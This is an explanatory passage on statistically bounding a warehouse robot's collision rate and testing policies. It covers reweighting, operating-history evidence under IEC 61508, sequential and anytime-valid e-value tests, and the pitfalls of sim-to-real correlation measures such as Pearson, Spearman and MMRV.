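### Reweighting and stratified sampling

Testers often deliberately test a difficult condition more than it occurs in use, to learn more about it. Suppose 10% of the robot's runs are on wet floors, but the makers do half their trials there. *Reweighting* corrects for this by multiplying each result by its condition's share in use divided by its share in the trials, which is 0.2 for a wet floor and 1.8 for a dry one. Three collisions in 300 trials give a failure rate of 1% before reweighting. The reweighted estimate is 0.2% if all three happened on wet floors and 1.8% if they all happened on dry floors.

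If wet floors really make up 20% of runs, the correct wet-floor estimate is 0.4%, so an error in the assumed shares directly affects the estimate. Reweighting cannot correct for a condition that has no trials or that nobody recorded. If the trials produce no collisions, the estimate is zero whatever the weights.

In *stratified sampling*, the makers divide the operating distribution into classes (strata) and fix the number of trials in each. With 270 trials on dry floors and 30 on wet ones, in proportion to use, 300 clean trials still give an overall bound of 0.99%. Fixing the split also guarantees wet floors their 30 trials, where purely random selection might give them 20 or 40. But the bound for wet floors alone is 9.5%. An equal split of 150 and 150 lowers that to 2.0% but raises the overall bound to 1.8%, because the makers have done fewer trials on the dry floors where the robot spends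 most of its time. With many strata, each gets few trials. Ten kinds of floor and five kinds of clothing would leave six trials for each combination.

### Operating history under IEC 61508

Manufacturers may have years of records from existing products and want to use them instead of running new trials. The safety standard IEC 61508 has an annex on inferring the reliability of existing software from its operating history. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. It also reports that, according to assessors, a sizeable number of developers want to simply put their logged hours into the formula.

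In one of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a client wants to use an operating system for a safety function that must fail less than once in 10 million hours. The client has records of about 100 million failure-free hours, and the formula requires only 30 million. They still reject the claim, because the calculation is valid only if the inputs in the new use have the same distribution as those in the records. For an operating system, one input is the whole sequence of what arrives between start-up and shut-down, including its timing. Such a sequence almost never occurs twice, and they see no practical way to show that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin points out that the annex nevertheless describes the method as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

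Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "the same distribution" means identical, and they give the example of a maintenance mode. Some critical software has a mode that lets engineers inspect its internal data, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. In this mode, the software routinely fails at its normal job. The developer knows the combination, but a customer may not, and the operating records the developer hands over usually leave out maintenance sessions as irrelevant. If the combination occasionally occurs in the customer's application, the software will fail there, even though the old and new inputs match in every other respect.

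The formula for untested situations shows how close to identical the inputs have to be. If the software spends one run in 10,000 in maintenance mode, the bound rises by at most one in 10,000. That hardly matters for the warehouse robot's 1% claim, but it is a thousand times the failure rate in a claim of one failure in 10 million runs. The mismatch has to be smaller than the claimed failure rate, so "identical" is a fair description of what the inputs must be at the rates IEC 61508 deals with.

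Ladkin and Littlewood also require the software to start each run from a known state, or the tester to exclude runs that did not. A robot that updates its map all day breaks this rule, since its hundredth run depends on the previous 99. Restarting it before every trial would help make the trials independent, but would test only a freshly started robot, while the one in the warehouse will have been on for ten hours.

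### What survives a software update

Strictly, a bound applies only to the version tested, because an update could have changed anything. Hidden dependencies make it risky to keep the evidence even for the parts that the update did not touch. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had explicitly tried to avoid any dependence on satellite positioning and assured assessors that the software did not use it. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

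The makers can check some of the old evidence by feeding the sensor recordings from the 300 trials to the new program and comparing its commands with the old ones. A trial in which every command matches would have ended the same way, so they repeat only the others. This works for a small fix to conventional code, but a retrained neural network will probably give slightly different commands in nearly every run, so few of the old trials would still count. The method also fails if the engineers wrote the update to prevent a collision that happened in one of those trials. The 300 situations are then no longer a random sample for the new program, which may handle the situation that went wrong but not similar ones.

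*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier version's results to make the estimate for a new version more precise. The method requires results from both versions in some of the same situations, and how far it reduces the number of trials needed depends on how strongly those results are correlated. If neither version has ever failed, the correlation between their failures can't be measured.

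Evidence gathered under old conditions may count for little under new ones, even when the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under a deliberately cautious Bayesian calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work. Evidence from before an update would probably carry over no better, since an update's effects are harder to list than those of the weather.

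### Collisions that nobody records

If the makers notice only a share *s* of collisions and miss the others at random, they have to divide the bound by *s*. For example, if they notice 80% of collisions, the bound rises from 0.99% to 1.2%. Misses are rarely random, though. If the contact sensor does not register brushes against sleeves, the trials provide no bound on how often they happen.

Trials in which an operator intervenes are harder to classify. Suppose an operator presses the emergency stop in 6 of the 300 trials and no collision occurs. Counting those six as successes gives a bound of 0.99%, and counting them as failures gives 3.9%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct from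 the logs what would have happened without it, which depends on a model of how everyone else would have moved. They also find that when records leave out the type of failure, even trying to use them conservatively can produce dangerously optimistic claims. For the warehouse, the log should record where the people were at each emergency stop, as well as the stop itself.

Scoring rules can prevent some errors. In the procedure that Abuelsamen treats as the field's reference, the team writes down the success criteria before the run, and someone who did not write them does the scoring. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of robots for endoscopy, an external evaluator agreed with the live record on all 546 scored trials. That is good evidence that the criteria were clear, but weaker evidence that nothing went unnoticed, because the study could not recover the number of emergency stops from video and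 had to rely on the live record alone.

### Why the idealised calculation is still useful

No real test meets all these conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system and environment is normally wrong. Strigini argues that it is still useful to check whether a claim would hold under the best possible conditions, because this shows how overoptimistic the claim is.

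Suppose a supplier offers 300 collision-free trials as proof that its robot hits someone less than once in a million runs. Under perfect conditions, the trials support a bound of 1%. With sessions correlated at 0.5, 80% of collisions noticed and 2% of situations untested, they support a bound of about 8.5%. Both figures are far too high to support the claim, so the buyer doesn't need to settle which is right. But a claim that passes the idealised calculation may still be false, and then the buyer does need to ask about damp floors and camera mounts.

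Rough figures can also show where to focus effort. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a system that fails if a single part breaks, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The part has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the backup 1 in 100. Engineers who assume the program practically never fails will try to improve the single part. But if the tests can justify only a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the program, it and its backup will fail together about 1 time in 10,000, assuming they fail independently, and the engineers should work on that pair first. An estimate within a factor of ten of the true value is often enough for such a decision.

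## Can testing stop early without spoiling the result?

The bounds so far assume that the makers choose the number of trials in advance and keep to it. Most people testing an expensive robot would rather not. They would like to stop early and save money if the first 200 runs go well, or keep testing if run 290 ends in a collision, in the hope that later successes will offset it. With an ordinary test, doing either invalidates the 5% guarantee.

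### What repeated checking does to the error rate

A robot that hits the dummy in exactly 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test. If its makers respond to one collision by extending the test to 473 runs and allowing one collision, its overall chance of passing rises to 7.6%. A second extension, to 628 runs with two collisions allowed, raises this to 9.3%. After four extensions, it is about 12%.

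Medical researchers faced the same problem in drug trials. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a two-page note in which McPherson showed doctors that testing the accumulating data ten times raises a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. The remedy was a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten looks, with their number and timing fixed in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tester who watches an ordinary p-value continuously, with no limit on the number of looks, is certain to get a significant result eventually, even when there is no real effect.

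Checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data is common and often innocent. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this. They also quote a psychologist who added subjects in small batches and checked along the way, which at the time "seemed like saving money", but who later disowned the finding.

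### Wald's test for a failure rate

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test with no fixed length, which manufacturers first used for quality control. The tester names two failure rates: the limit to rule out, $p_0$, and a lower *design rate*, $p_1$, which the robot is supposed to meet. After *n* runs with *k* collisions, the tester computes how many times more probable those results are at the design rate than at the limit:

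$$\Lambda_n = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

Testing continues until this ratio rises above an upper threshold and the robot passes, or falls below a lower one and the robot fails. If the tester accepts a risk $\alpha$ of passing a robot at the limit and a risk $\beta$ of failing one that meets the design rate, Wald's thresholds are approximately $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 20%, the thresholds are 16 and 0.21.

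Suppose the warehouse robot's makers want to rule out a 1% collision rate and designed the robot for 0.1%. Each clean run multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091, and each collision multiplies it by 0.1. The robot passes if its first 307 runs are all clean. A collision in the first 83 runs takes the ratio below 0.21 and ends the test, while a single later collision only means the robot needs more clean runs to pass. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same two error rates needs fewer runs on average if the true collision rate is either 1% or 0.1%.

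### The ratio as a gambler's winnings

The modern form keeps the ratio but treats it as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets, run after run, that the robot is better than the limit. At a true collision rate of exactly 1%, the bet is fair. The gambler's money is multiplied on average by

$$0.99 \times \frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$$

If the true rate is higher than 1%, the average is below 1 and the gambler loses money in the long run.

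Suppose many robots all collide in exactly 1% of runs, and a different gambler bets on each. The bets are fair, so the average holding stays at 1 however the gamblers decide when to stop. If more than one in 20 stopped with 20 units or more, their holdings alone would bring the average above 1. So a bad robot has at most a 5% chance of *ever* taking the score to 20. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. A test of this kind is *anytime-valid*, meaning its error rate holds whenever the tester chooses to stop.

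The score is an example of an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the robot collides in at least 1% of runs. An e-value counts against the hypothesis when it is large, unlike a p-value, which does so when it is small. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the "e" stands for both "evidence" and "expectation". *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistics, calls a score of this kind an *e-process* when the tester updates it after every observation.

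### The warehouse robot with and without a plan

With the threshold at 20, the robot passes after 332 collision-free runs. A collision divides the score by ten, and the robot then needs about 254 more collision-free runs to make up for it.

| Collisions | Fixed test planned for that number | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 runs | 332 runs |
| 1 | 473 runs | 587 runs |
| 2 | 628 runs | 842 runs |

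Every entry in the betting column is higher, but with a fixed test, the makers have to pick one row before they start. If they pick the first, a collision on run 298 ends the test and wastes the 297 runs before it. In the betting test, they move down a row and continue. A robot that meets its design rate of 0.1% has a 72% chance of passing the betting test at run 332, against 74% for the fixed test. If the makers keep going, it will eventually pass, after about 445 runs on average.

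The makers have only about 300 physical trials, though, and 300 clean runs bring the score to 15.1. If they cannot run any more, they should use the fixed test. The betting test suits a team that could run a few hundred more trials if necessary.

It also works best when the design rate is close to the robot's true collision rate. With these bets, the score tends to shrink over time for any robot whose true rate is above roughly 0.4%, even though a rate of 0.5% is well within the limit. The usual protection, called the method of mixtures, is to split the opening unit among several design rates and add up the winnings.

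*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses a different bet to test whether, in at least 10% of steps, a robot ends up closer to an obstacle than its model predicted. In the paper's worked example, each step without such an error multiplies the score by 1.05, and each error multiplies it by 0.55. The score passes 20 after 62 error-free steps. A fixed test would need only 29, but an error adds only about 12 more steps to the betting test.

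### Bounds that hold after every run

The same bets give an upper bound that the makers can check at any time. They keep a separate score for each candidate limit (0.5%, 0.6% and so on), and the bound is the highest candidate whose score has not yet reached 20. This series of bounds is called a *confidence sequence*. With 95% probability, all of its bounds are at or above the true failure probability, however long testing continues. An ordinary 95% bound has that guarantee only for a single number of runs chosen in advance.

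| Collisions in 300 runs | Fixed-sample bound | Anytime-valid bound, design rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 4.9% |

If there are no collisions, allowing testing to stop early barely changes the bound. With three collisions, it nearly doubles the bound, mainly because the makers chose a design rate for a robot ten times better than theirs seems to be. Using a mixture of design rates would reduce this increase.

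### Conditions that still apply

The makers are free to stop early, but not to choose which situations they test. If they pick easier aisles after seeing some results, the score no longer tests the robot against the operating distribution. Picking harder aisles on purpose is a good way to find faults, but those aisles don't represent the operating distribution either. Zhou and colleagues point out that a failure found this way proves a weakness, but passing such a search neither certifies the system nor measures its average performance.

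Clustered runs are still a problem. The guarantee covers a robot whose chance of a collision on the next run is at least 1% *whatever has happened so far*. That allows some kinds of dependence, such as a fault that makes further collisions more likely while the chance never falls below 1%. But damp mornings separated by long safe spells break the condition, because the chance may be far below 1% on a dry day. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which applies betting tests to systems of software agents, gives the extreme case, in which every run repeats the outcome of the first. If the first run is clean, the score eventually passes 20 even though the later runs add no evidence. As with the fixed test, the makers can count sessions instead of runs, but this leaves far fewer bets.

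Finally, a pass applies only to the period of the test. Reaching 20 is evidence that the robot's risk was below the limit at some point, so Trakas and colleagues leave a buffer between the rate they certify and the rate they need, in case the risk rises later. The software in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* keeps a certificate in force once issued, and in one check it did so through 340 consecutive failures. That is correct for this kind of test, but someone has to keep watching the robot after it passes.

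### Comparing robot policies

Most of the robotics work on early stopping is about deciding which of two policies is better, not measuring the gap between simulation and reality. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, present a method called STEP for trials that end in success or failure. The tester first sets the accepted error rate and a maximum number of trials per policy. For each number of trials up to that maximum, an optimisation program works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping. It spreads the error rate evenly over the trials and marks as many pairs as it can while keeping the risk of error within the allowance accumulated so far, even in the worst case of two equally good policies.

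On a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on whether the tester had set the maximum at 50, 200 or 500. It helped much less when the policies had similar success rates. None of the methods could separate two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials. If gaps of that size are real, confirming them takes up to about 500 trials per policy. When the researchers ran a standard fixed-size test after every trial, it exceeded its intended error rate, as expected.

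STEP's reported reduction of up to 32% in the number of runs is relative to other sequential methods. Over three simulated tasks, it needed 392 runs per policy, compared with 578 for an older method and 554 for a betting test. The betting test needs more runs partly because it stays valid with no maximum number of runs, which a lab with a fixed limit does not need.

A second method, N-SCORE, uses bets and accepts partial credit. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) score each run between 0 and 1 and multiply the evidence by $1+\xi(r_1-r_0)$, where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies and $\xi$ is the size of the bet, which can change between runs. For a 5% error rate, testing stops when the evidence reaches 20. They reanalysed 500 hardware runs covering five tasks. STEP, using only success or failure, would have needed 376 of them, and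 N-SCORE needed 286. An older betting method with the same partial credit needed slightly fewer, 260, which is close to the saving of up to 50% on hardware that the paper reports. So on these tasks the finer scoring probably mattered more than the choice of betting method. The warehouse robot's closest distance to the dummy could serve as a finer score, but a larger average distance would not prove a lower collision rate.

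### Using a simulator to plan the physical trials

Ranking five policies means comparing 10 pairs, and ranking ten means comparing 45. The simplest safe method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the total error allowance equally among the pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead reassigns a pair's share to the undecided pairs once physical trials have settled that comparison, so harder comparisons end up with larger allowances. The method also directs more trials to policies whose comparisons are still undecided.

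A simulator can set each pair's initial slice of the error allowance. Suppose the total allowance is 10% and three policies deliver on time in 90%, 85% and 60% of simulated runs. AnyRank makes each pair's slice proportional to $e^{\gamma d}$, where *d* is the simulated gap between the two policies and $\gamma$ sets how strongly that gap affects the slice. With $\gamma = 10$, the pairs 30, 25 and 5 points apart get 5.9%, 3.6% and 0.5%. If the simulator is right, the two wide gaps take few physical trials to confirm, and then the whole 10% is available for the close pair.

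If the simulator is wrong, the makers lose time, but the limit on the error rate still holds. The slices add up to 10% whatever the simulator predicts, the makers fix them before the first physical trial, and only physical results can settle a pair. One experiment used predictions from a learned video simulator whose scores had a correlation of 0.05 with the real scores for six of the seven policies. With those predictions, AnyRank needed about as many trials as it did with no simulator.

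A good simulator did not help much either, cutting the number of trials from 204 to 195 on a towel-folding task where the correlation was 0.89. The main saving, around 50% compared with Bonferroni, came from ranking four policies on hardware data. Versions of the method that ignored the predictions saved about as much, so most of the benefit comes from passing on the error allowance. In synthetic tests with up to 5,000 trials per policy, the saving was 8% for five policies and 37% for ten.

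The warehouse robot's makers can use their simulator to choose the design rate. Their million simulated runs gave a collision rate of 0.2%. If they bet on that figure instead of 0.1%, a robot with no collisions passes after 373 runs instead of 332, but each collision adds 200 runs instead of 254. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) likewise uses simulators to set the size of the bets, so a poor simulator can widen the confidence sequence but cannot invalidate it.

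### Why a low bound still takes about 3/p₀ runs

A comparison of two policies can finish quickly when the gap between them is large, because the gap shows up in almost any small set of runs. But if both policies complete 300 runs without a collision, N-SCORE multiplies its evidence by exactly 1 each time, so the score doesn't change. Even a clear winner may be unsafe, because a policy that collides in 2% of runs is better than one that collides in 4%, but 2% may still be too high.

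To show that one robot's collision rate is below a limit $p_0$, the makers need clean runs to count as evidence, and there is a ceiling on how much each can count. Say that a clean run multiplies the score by *c* and a collision multiplies it by *f*. The bet must be no better than fair for a robot at the limit, so

$$(1-p_0)\,c + p_0 f \le 1$$

Because *f* cannot be negative, *c* can be at most $1/(1-p_0)$. Reaching a score of 20 therefore takes at least $\ln 20 / (-\ln(1-p_0))$ clean runs. This is exactly the length of the fixed test, or about $3/p_0$. For a 1% limit, no betting strategy can reach 20 before run 299. The fastest strategy bets everything on every run being clean, so a single collision permanently reduces its score to zero.

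Showing that a robot collides less than once in a million runs takes at least about 3 million runs. If the makers bet on a design rate of one in 10 million, a robot with no collisions passes after 3.3 million runs. A robot whose true rate is one in 10 million will occasionally collide, so it would need about 4.5 million runs on average.

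## Does a simulator that ranks policies correctly also predict how often they fail?

Bounding the collision rate of a single policy can use up all 300 of the makers' physical trials, so they can't do it for every candidate and would like to compare the candidates in simulation first. To check whether a simulator is good enough for this, researchers usually run several policies both in simulation and on hardware and measure how well the scores agree. A simulator can be perfect on one measure of agreement and poor on another.

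### Four measures on one small table

Suppose the makers have four policies, A to D, and know exactly how often each one collides. One simulator predicts half the true collision rate for every policy, so it ranks them correctly. Another predicts rates closer to the truth but puts A and B in the wrong order, and C and D too.

| Policy | Physical rate | Halving simulator | Swapping simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
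| A | 8% | 4% | 6.5% |
| B | 6% | 3% | 7% |
| C | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| D | 2% | 1% | 3.5% |

The *sim-to-real correlation* is the Pearson correlation between the simulated rates $q_i$ and the physical rates $p_i$, where a bar marks an average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2\,\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope or intercept. Halving every rate, or adding ten percentage points to each, therefore leaves the correlation unchanged. For the swapping simulator, it is 13 divided by the square root of 12.5 × 20, or 0.82.

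*Spearman rank correlation* applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. With *n* policies and no ties, the formula simplifies to $1 - 6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's simulated and physical rank. The swapping simulator ranks every policy one place too high or too low, so its rank correlation is 0.6.

Spearman's measure treats a swap of two nearly equal policies like a swap of a good one and a bad one. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) weights each mistake by how far apart the two policies really are:

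$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j \; |p_i-p_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the wrong order in simulation}\,\right]$$

For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest gap in physical performance, or zero if there are none. The tester then averages these values over all policies.

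*Calibration error* measures how far the simulated rates are from the hardware rates, regardless of how the policies rank. Here it is the average size of the performance gap between simulation and hardware over the four policies.

| Measure | Halving simulator | Swapping simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| MMRV | 0 | 2 points |
| Calibration error | 2.5 points | 1.25 points |

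The halving simulator scores perfectly on the first three measures, yet the robot will hit people twice as often as the simulator predicts. If the warehouse's limit were 3%, the makers would approve B, C and D, although only D meets it. The error is easy to overlook when researchers report success rates, as they usually do, because the predicted rates of 96% to 99% look close to the true rates of 92% to 98%.

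Good calibration doesn't guarantee the right order either. Suppose four similar policies collide in 4.3%, 4.1%, 3.9% and 3.7% of physical runs, and a simulator predicts 3.7%, 3.9%, 4.1% and 4.3%. The average error is only 0.4 points, but the order is reversed and both correlations are −1. The MMRV is 0.5 points, because misranking policies this similar does little harm.

### Where the measures come from

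Kadian and colleagues proposed judging simulators this way in 2019, in the study of nine navigation programs that found robots sliding along simulated walls. They called their measure the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. For success rates, it rose from 0.18 to 0.84 when they changed the simulator's settings.

SIMPLER (2024) applied the idea to robot arms, with simulated copies of real test set-ups, and introduced MMRV. Its developers identified differences in appearance and in control as the main obstacles, according to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). (VLA stands for vision-language-action, a type of policy that works from camera images and written instructions.)

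### Strong results

Papers on several simulators released in 2026 report correlations of about 0.9 or more between simulated and physical results. For *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built over 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. They compared policies' success at picking up objects in simulation with 752 physical attempts from RoboArena, a shared testing project. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the Spearman correlation 0.98. The comparison provides little evidence about calibration, because a simulated attempt succeeds if the object rises by 1 centimetre, while the physical scores include partial credit. There were fewer physical attempts at opening and closing drawers and cupboards, and the correlations for those tasks were positive but less certain.

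Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldComposer*, turned panoramic photographs into simulated rooms and found a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and physical success rates. They tested four policies at four levels of difficulty, from familiar scenes to unfamiliar scenes with unfamiliar objects, and averaged the results over three tasks. Each configuration had 100 simulated trials and 20 physical ones. They also report that the points lie close to the line where the two rates are equal, which is some evidence that the simulator predicts how often policies fail as well as how they rank.

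*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated scenes from ordinary video. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, the mean Pearson correlation was 0.911 and the MMRV was 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points of success.

A learned video simulator predicts the next camera image from recent images and the robot's commands, without physics equations. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested four policies, including versions saved partway through training, on four tasks. Each policy faced the same 20 starting arrangements in the simulator and on the robot. The scores correlated strongly, but on three of the four tasks they tended to be slightly higher in simulation. Wang and colleagues argue that this bias does not make the simulator less useful, since a policy that does much better in simulation will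 probably do better in reality. That is reasonable for choosing among policies, but a warehouse that used the simulator to estimate how often a robot fails would tend to underestimate it.

In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared four methods of training a robot from videos of people to see which worked best. For each method, they trained separate policies for the simulator and the real robot on each of four tasks. They found a Pearson correlation of 0.894 between simulated and real results, a Spearman correlation of 0.851 and an MMRV of 0.06. This supports using simulation to choose a training method, but doesn't show that a particular policy will behave the same way in simulation and on a real robot.

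### Weak results

*A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, August 2026) compared nine policies that appear on both the simulated and physical leaderboards of *RoboDojo*. The Spearman correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.58 for success rates and only 0.18 for how far each policy got through its tasks.

Part of this disagreement comes from the comparison itself. *RoboDojo* has 42 simulated tasks, all on one two-armed robot, and 18 physical tasks on three kinds of robot. Only six tasks have comparable simulated and physical versions. A policy's rank could therefore change even if the simulator were perfect, because the tasks differ. The physical success rates are also too low to rank most of the policies reliably. Eight of the nine policies succeeded in fewer than 5% of their physical runs. The percentages correspond to about 170 runs per policy,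 so the second-placed policy had eight successes and the two tied for sixth had three each.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* gives a cleaner comparison, because the physical and simulated tasks match. It tests five policies on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real arm, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 physical ones. The tests varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. The simulators' average Spearman correlations were 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER.

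Those averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when the wording changed, but had a rank correlation of zero when the scene's appearance changed. A simulator that passes a test on one kind of variation may be useless for another, so the warehouse robot's makers should check agreement separately for wet floors, poor light and reflective clothing.

### What separates the strong cases from the weak ones

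The need for precise contact is one likely cause. On the six comparable *RoboDojo* tasks, Liu, Shen and colleagues found the largest drops in performance from simulation to reality in sorting objects, hanging mugs and inserting tubes. Some policies had milder drops in stacking bowls and sweeping blocks. Policies on average got further in reality than in simulation when filling a pen holder. A small error in the simulated contact can turn a success into a failure when a tube has to line up with its hole, but it matters less for a pen, which can enter its holder in many positions.

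The simplified contact rules in most simulators make such errors likely. Aljalbout and colleagues list common shortcuts, such as treating a contact area as a few points or the surfaces as springs. These can produce unstable grasps and forces that would not exist in reality. Some developers compensate by hand, as Xiao and colleagues did when they adjusted the friction of selected objects and of the gripper's fingertips, mainly to improve stacking and insertion.

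A policy trained only on real camera images may do badly in simulation just because the simulated images are unfamiliar, whatever its ability in reality. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, training the five policies briefly on data from REALM raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875 and lowered the MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Too much of this training can have the opposite effect, because policies memorise fixed movements and their simulated scores no longer reflect how well they cope with change.

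The same work also compared how much different changes hurt the policies' performance. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt it most, followed by a new layout, while changes in appearance hardly mattered. In REALM, new objects also did the most harm and changes in appearance the least, but in VLA-Arena a new layout did far more harm than new objects. REALM also ranked the policies best, though three simulators are only weak evidence that those that reproduce these effects generally rank policies better. Comparing the effect of each change is still sensible, because a good overall correlation is not reassuring if a wet floor triples the real robot's collision rate but barely changes the simulated one.

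### How uncertain a correlation is

A correlation across policies has one data point per policy, however many runs lie behind each point. An approximate 95% interval, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of policies. It treats them as a random sample from some larger population of policies, which they rarely are.

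| Policies | Interval for an observed correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 |

With four policies, a correlation of 0.9 could come from a simulator that is nearly perfect or from one whose scores tend to fall as real success rates rise. The 752 physical attempts behind the *MolmoSpaces* result make each policy's score more precise, but the sample size for the correlation is still the number of policies. The *WorldComposer* result has 16 points from only four policies, so its interval is probably wider than the one in the table's row for 16.

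Low correlations are just as uncertain. Liu, Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 with nine policies, and the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. Their result is a good reason to doubt that simulated rankings carry over to reality in general, but it doesn't prove that this simulator ranks policies badly.

With too few physical trials per policy, even a perfect simulator will seem to disagree with reality. Suppose the makers divide their 300 physical trials equally among the four policies in the first table. With 75 trials each, they expect about 6, 4.5, 3 and 1.5 collisions. The actual counts vary so much by chance that A, the worst policy, will have no more collisions than B more than a third of the time. Even if the simulator's rates were exactly right, the measured correlation would typically be only about 0.7.

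### How a bad policy can improve the score

Adding one very bad policy can make almost any simulator look good. For example, adding a fifth policy that collides in 50% of runs, both physically and in simulation, raises the swapping simulator's correlation from 0.82 to 0.998 and its Spearman correlation from 0.6 to 0.8. The MMRV and calibration error both fall. But the simulator is no better at telling apart the four policies that the makers might use.

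In general, if the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$ and are unrelated to the policies' true rates, which have a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, the correlation is about

$$r \approx \frac{\sigma_p}{\sqrt{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

With errors of 5 points, the correlation is 0.99 for policies whose results spread over 30 points and 0.37 for policies whose results spread over 2. A research group that includes half-trained policies will therefore report a higher correlation than a company comparing five nearly finished ones, even with the same simulator.

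On the *RoboDojo* leaderboards, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 17.1% of physical runs and 8.7% of simulated ones, well ahead of the other eight policies on hardware. The Pearson correlation between the published simulated and physical success rates is 0.71 across all nine policies, but only 0.19 without π0.5.

Pooling easy and hard tasks has a similar effect. In the simulated results of Xiao and colleagues, the four training methods succeeded on average 65% of the time at placing a mug on a plate, but only 13% at fitting a ring onto a peg. Replacing each method's score with the average for its task removes every difference between the methods, yet the resulting scores still correlate at 0.85 with the originals. A pooled correlation of 0.89 between simulation and reality could therefore come mostly from the same tasks being hard in both. Ranawaka and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating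 a separate correlation for each task and averaging them, though each correlation is based on only five types of policy.

### Tuning a simulator on the policies used to test it

Developers often adjust a simulator until its scores match physical results. This is good engineering, but they then can't use the same results to test how well the simulator will predict a new policy's score. A simulator that ordered four policies at random would get the order exactly right 1 time in 24. If developers tried ten settings that each gave an independent random order, there would be a 35% chance that at least one order was exactly right.

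Choosing between simulators raises the same concern. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* picked REALM because it agreed best with the physical results, then used the same five policies to measure the benefit of extra training. A random ordering of five policies has a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more with the physical ranking about 12% of the time, so some of REALM's lead over the other simulators may be luck. A fairer test would fix all the settings first and then use policies that had no part in choosing them.

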